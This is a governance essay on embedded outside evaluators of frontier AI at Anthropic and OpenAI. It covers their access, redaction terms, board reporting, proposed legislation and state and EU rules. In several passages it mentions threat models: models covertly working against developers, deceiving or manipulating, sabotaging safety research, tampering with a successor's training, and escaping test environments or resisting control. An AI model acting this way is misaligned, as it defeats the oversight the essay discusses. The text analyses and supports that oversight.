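*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received company computers, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.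 The six are kept separate from the rest of METR because evaluators also work with competing companies.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as text that would reproduce confidential intellectual property, and Anthropic makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR can still tell the public what access it received. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

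METR's work under earlier, less generous terms shows what this can add. 春夏冬 reports that on 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR published it without redactions or changes to its conclusions.

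Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily two weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced in October. Its reason is plausible, since a rival would benefit greatly from a list of methods that double a laboratory's speed. But without that evidence, readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as they previously did with Anthropic's.

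### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would each examine an agreed subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
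| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is to follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | On site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

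OpenAI grants the access that each subject requires, which can include saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. This is less access than a risk team employee would have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

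An agreed scope helps readers tell whether an evaluator answered the question. Apollo, for example, has four specific claims to test, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. A scope can also save time, because evaluators with access to everything can spend months deciding where to look. But a company may choose subjects on which it expects to do well. METR's freedom to search a whole training run for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed makes this harder.

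Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The limit on publishing what employees say protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives managers some control over the source most likely to reveal that a test never ran.

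### Whether directors see the findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have said much more about what outside evaluators may tell the public than about what they may tell directors. Neither company appears to have published a rule that an evaluator's full report must go to the board or a safety committee before managers can edit it. Management negotiated the evaluators' access at both companies, and the evaluators work with management's staff every day.

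Redacting a report to keep information from competitors is no reason to withhold the full version from directors, who already owe the company a duty to keep its secrets. Delaware law also lets a director inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. A member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee could therefore ask for METR's unredacted findings. But the member would have to know there was something worth asking for, and a busy director may well settle for the public version or a management summary.

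After reading the private version of Anthropic's August report, METR judged that two ways AI could sabotage safety research were riskier, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than public information implied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's directors may have received the private version. If they had only the public one, they knew less than the six people from METR, a nonprofit, who read the private one.

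The simplest remedy is a contract requiring evaluators to send their full report to the safety committee on the day management receives it, and to meet the committee without managers at least once a quarter. External accountants already have a similar arrangement with the audit committees of listed companies. The committee could also choose the evaluators and decide whether to renew their contract, so that they would not depend on the goodwill of the people they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Reporting the findings to a committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, would give them that weight more directly than publishing them in a blog post.

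### The proposal to make evaluators compulsory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that would require frontier companies to have embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He describes Anthropic's arrangement as a first step towards these rules. A careful company that voluntarily gives evaluators access loses time and risks criticism that its competitors avoid, so it makes sense for it to want a law that binds everyone.

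Critics object to Amodei's plan from opposite directions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that they would let established companies shape rules to their own advantage. Six resident evaluators would be a heavy burden for a start-up, but a size threshold like the one for banks would remove most of that problem. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That objection applies much more to voluntary evaluators than to government-appointed ones.

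Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

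Anthropic addressed part of this criticism in the October terms by giving up its veto over publication. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially, and it was discussing having METR and other nonprofits pay for some of the embedded work themselves. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models and most of them know one another. METR's criticism of Anthropic's safeguards suggests that it can be blunt despite those ties. The criticism about authority still applies, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it.

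Evaluators also need money that does not come from the companies. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consultancy that will also evaluate its models. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by 15 December, according to EconoTimes.

### What the law requires of senior management

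Three sets of rules for frontier AI affect how companies organise their oversight. Whether they apply depends on the computing power used to train a model, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties that bear on managers and directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance; give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel |
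| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, with enough staff and money |

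SB 53 does not require a board to have a risk committee or vote on anything. Its most useful provision for directors requires a large developer to share the reports it receives through its anonymous whistleblower channel, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company must not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Directors who receive a report can't easily claim later that nobody warned them, which could help shareholders prove a breach of the oversight duty. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer outside those teams might not be protected.

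The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have required companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, which leaves companies to design their own internal governance. A company can meet that kind of requirement with a management committee that has no contact with the board.

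The European code comes closest to Schuett's design. It suggests that a board committee oversee systemic risks, that executives take responsibility for managing them, and that someone such as a head of internal audit give the board independent assurance. These are examples, and a company can choose other arrangements suited to its size. Signing the code is voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that an audit team would help a company comply with the code.

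The thresholds suit catastrophic risks, which tend to grow with a model's abilities, but they do not cover companies such as Character.AI, which had many teenage users and far too little revenue to reach California's threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most safety reviews happen before a release, so a model that a company never releases can go unreviewed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while only staff are using a model, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Tests of the finished product could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development.

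This became more pressing in November 2026. Axios reported on the 24th that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

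Keeping a dangerous model from the public prevents some harms, such as criminals using it to write malware. But the company's own researchers would still use it, perhaps to build the next model, without the outside users and critics who find faults after a launch. The company would also gain an advantage over competitors, so managers would have a commercial reason to describe internal use as the safe option. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

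A board can deal with this by reviewing internal use on a fixed schedule. METR tried such a review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The review covered 16 February to 16 March, regardless of any planned product launches.

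SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Since managers have to prepare these summaries anyway, giving directors the full assessments at the same time would take almost no extra work.

A board could require managers to notify it, without waiting for a quarterly meeting, before staff start using a much stronger model, after any model escapes from a test environment, and when AI's contribution to research passes a set level. People will disagree about whether that level has been passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.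 A board that discussed safety only before product launches might never have heard about that disagreement.
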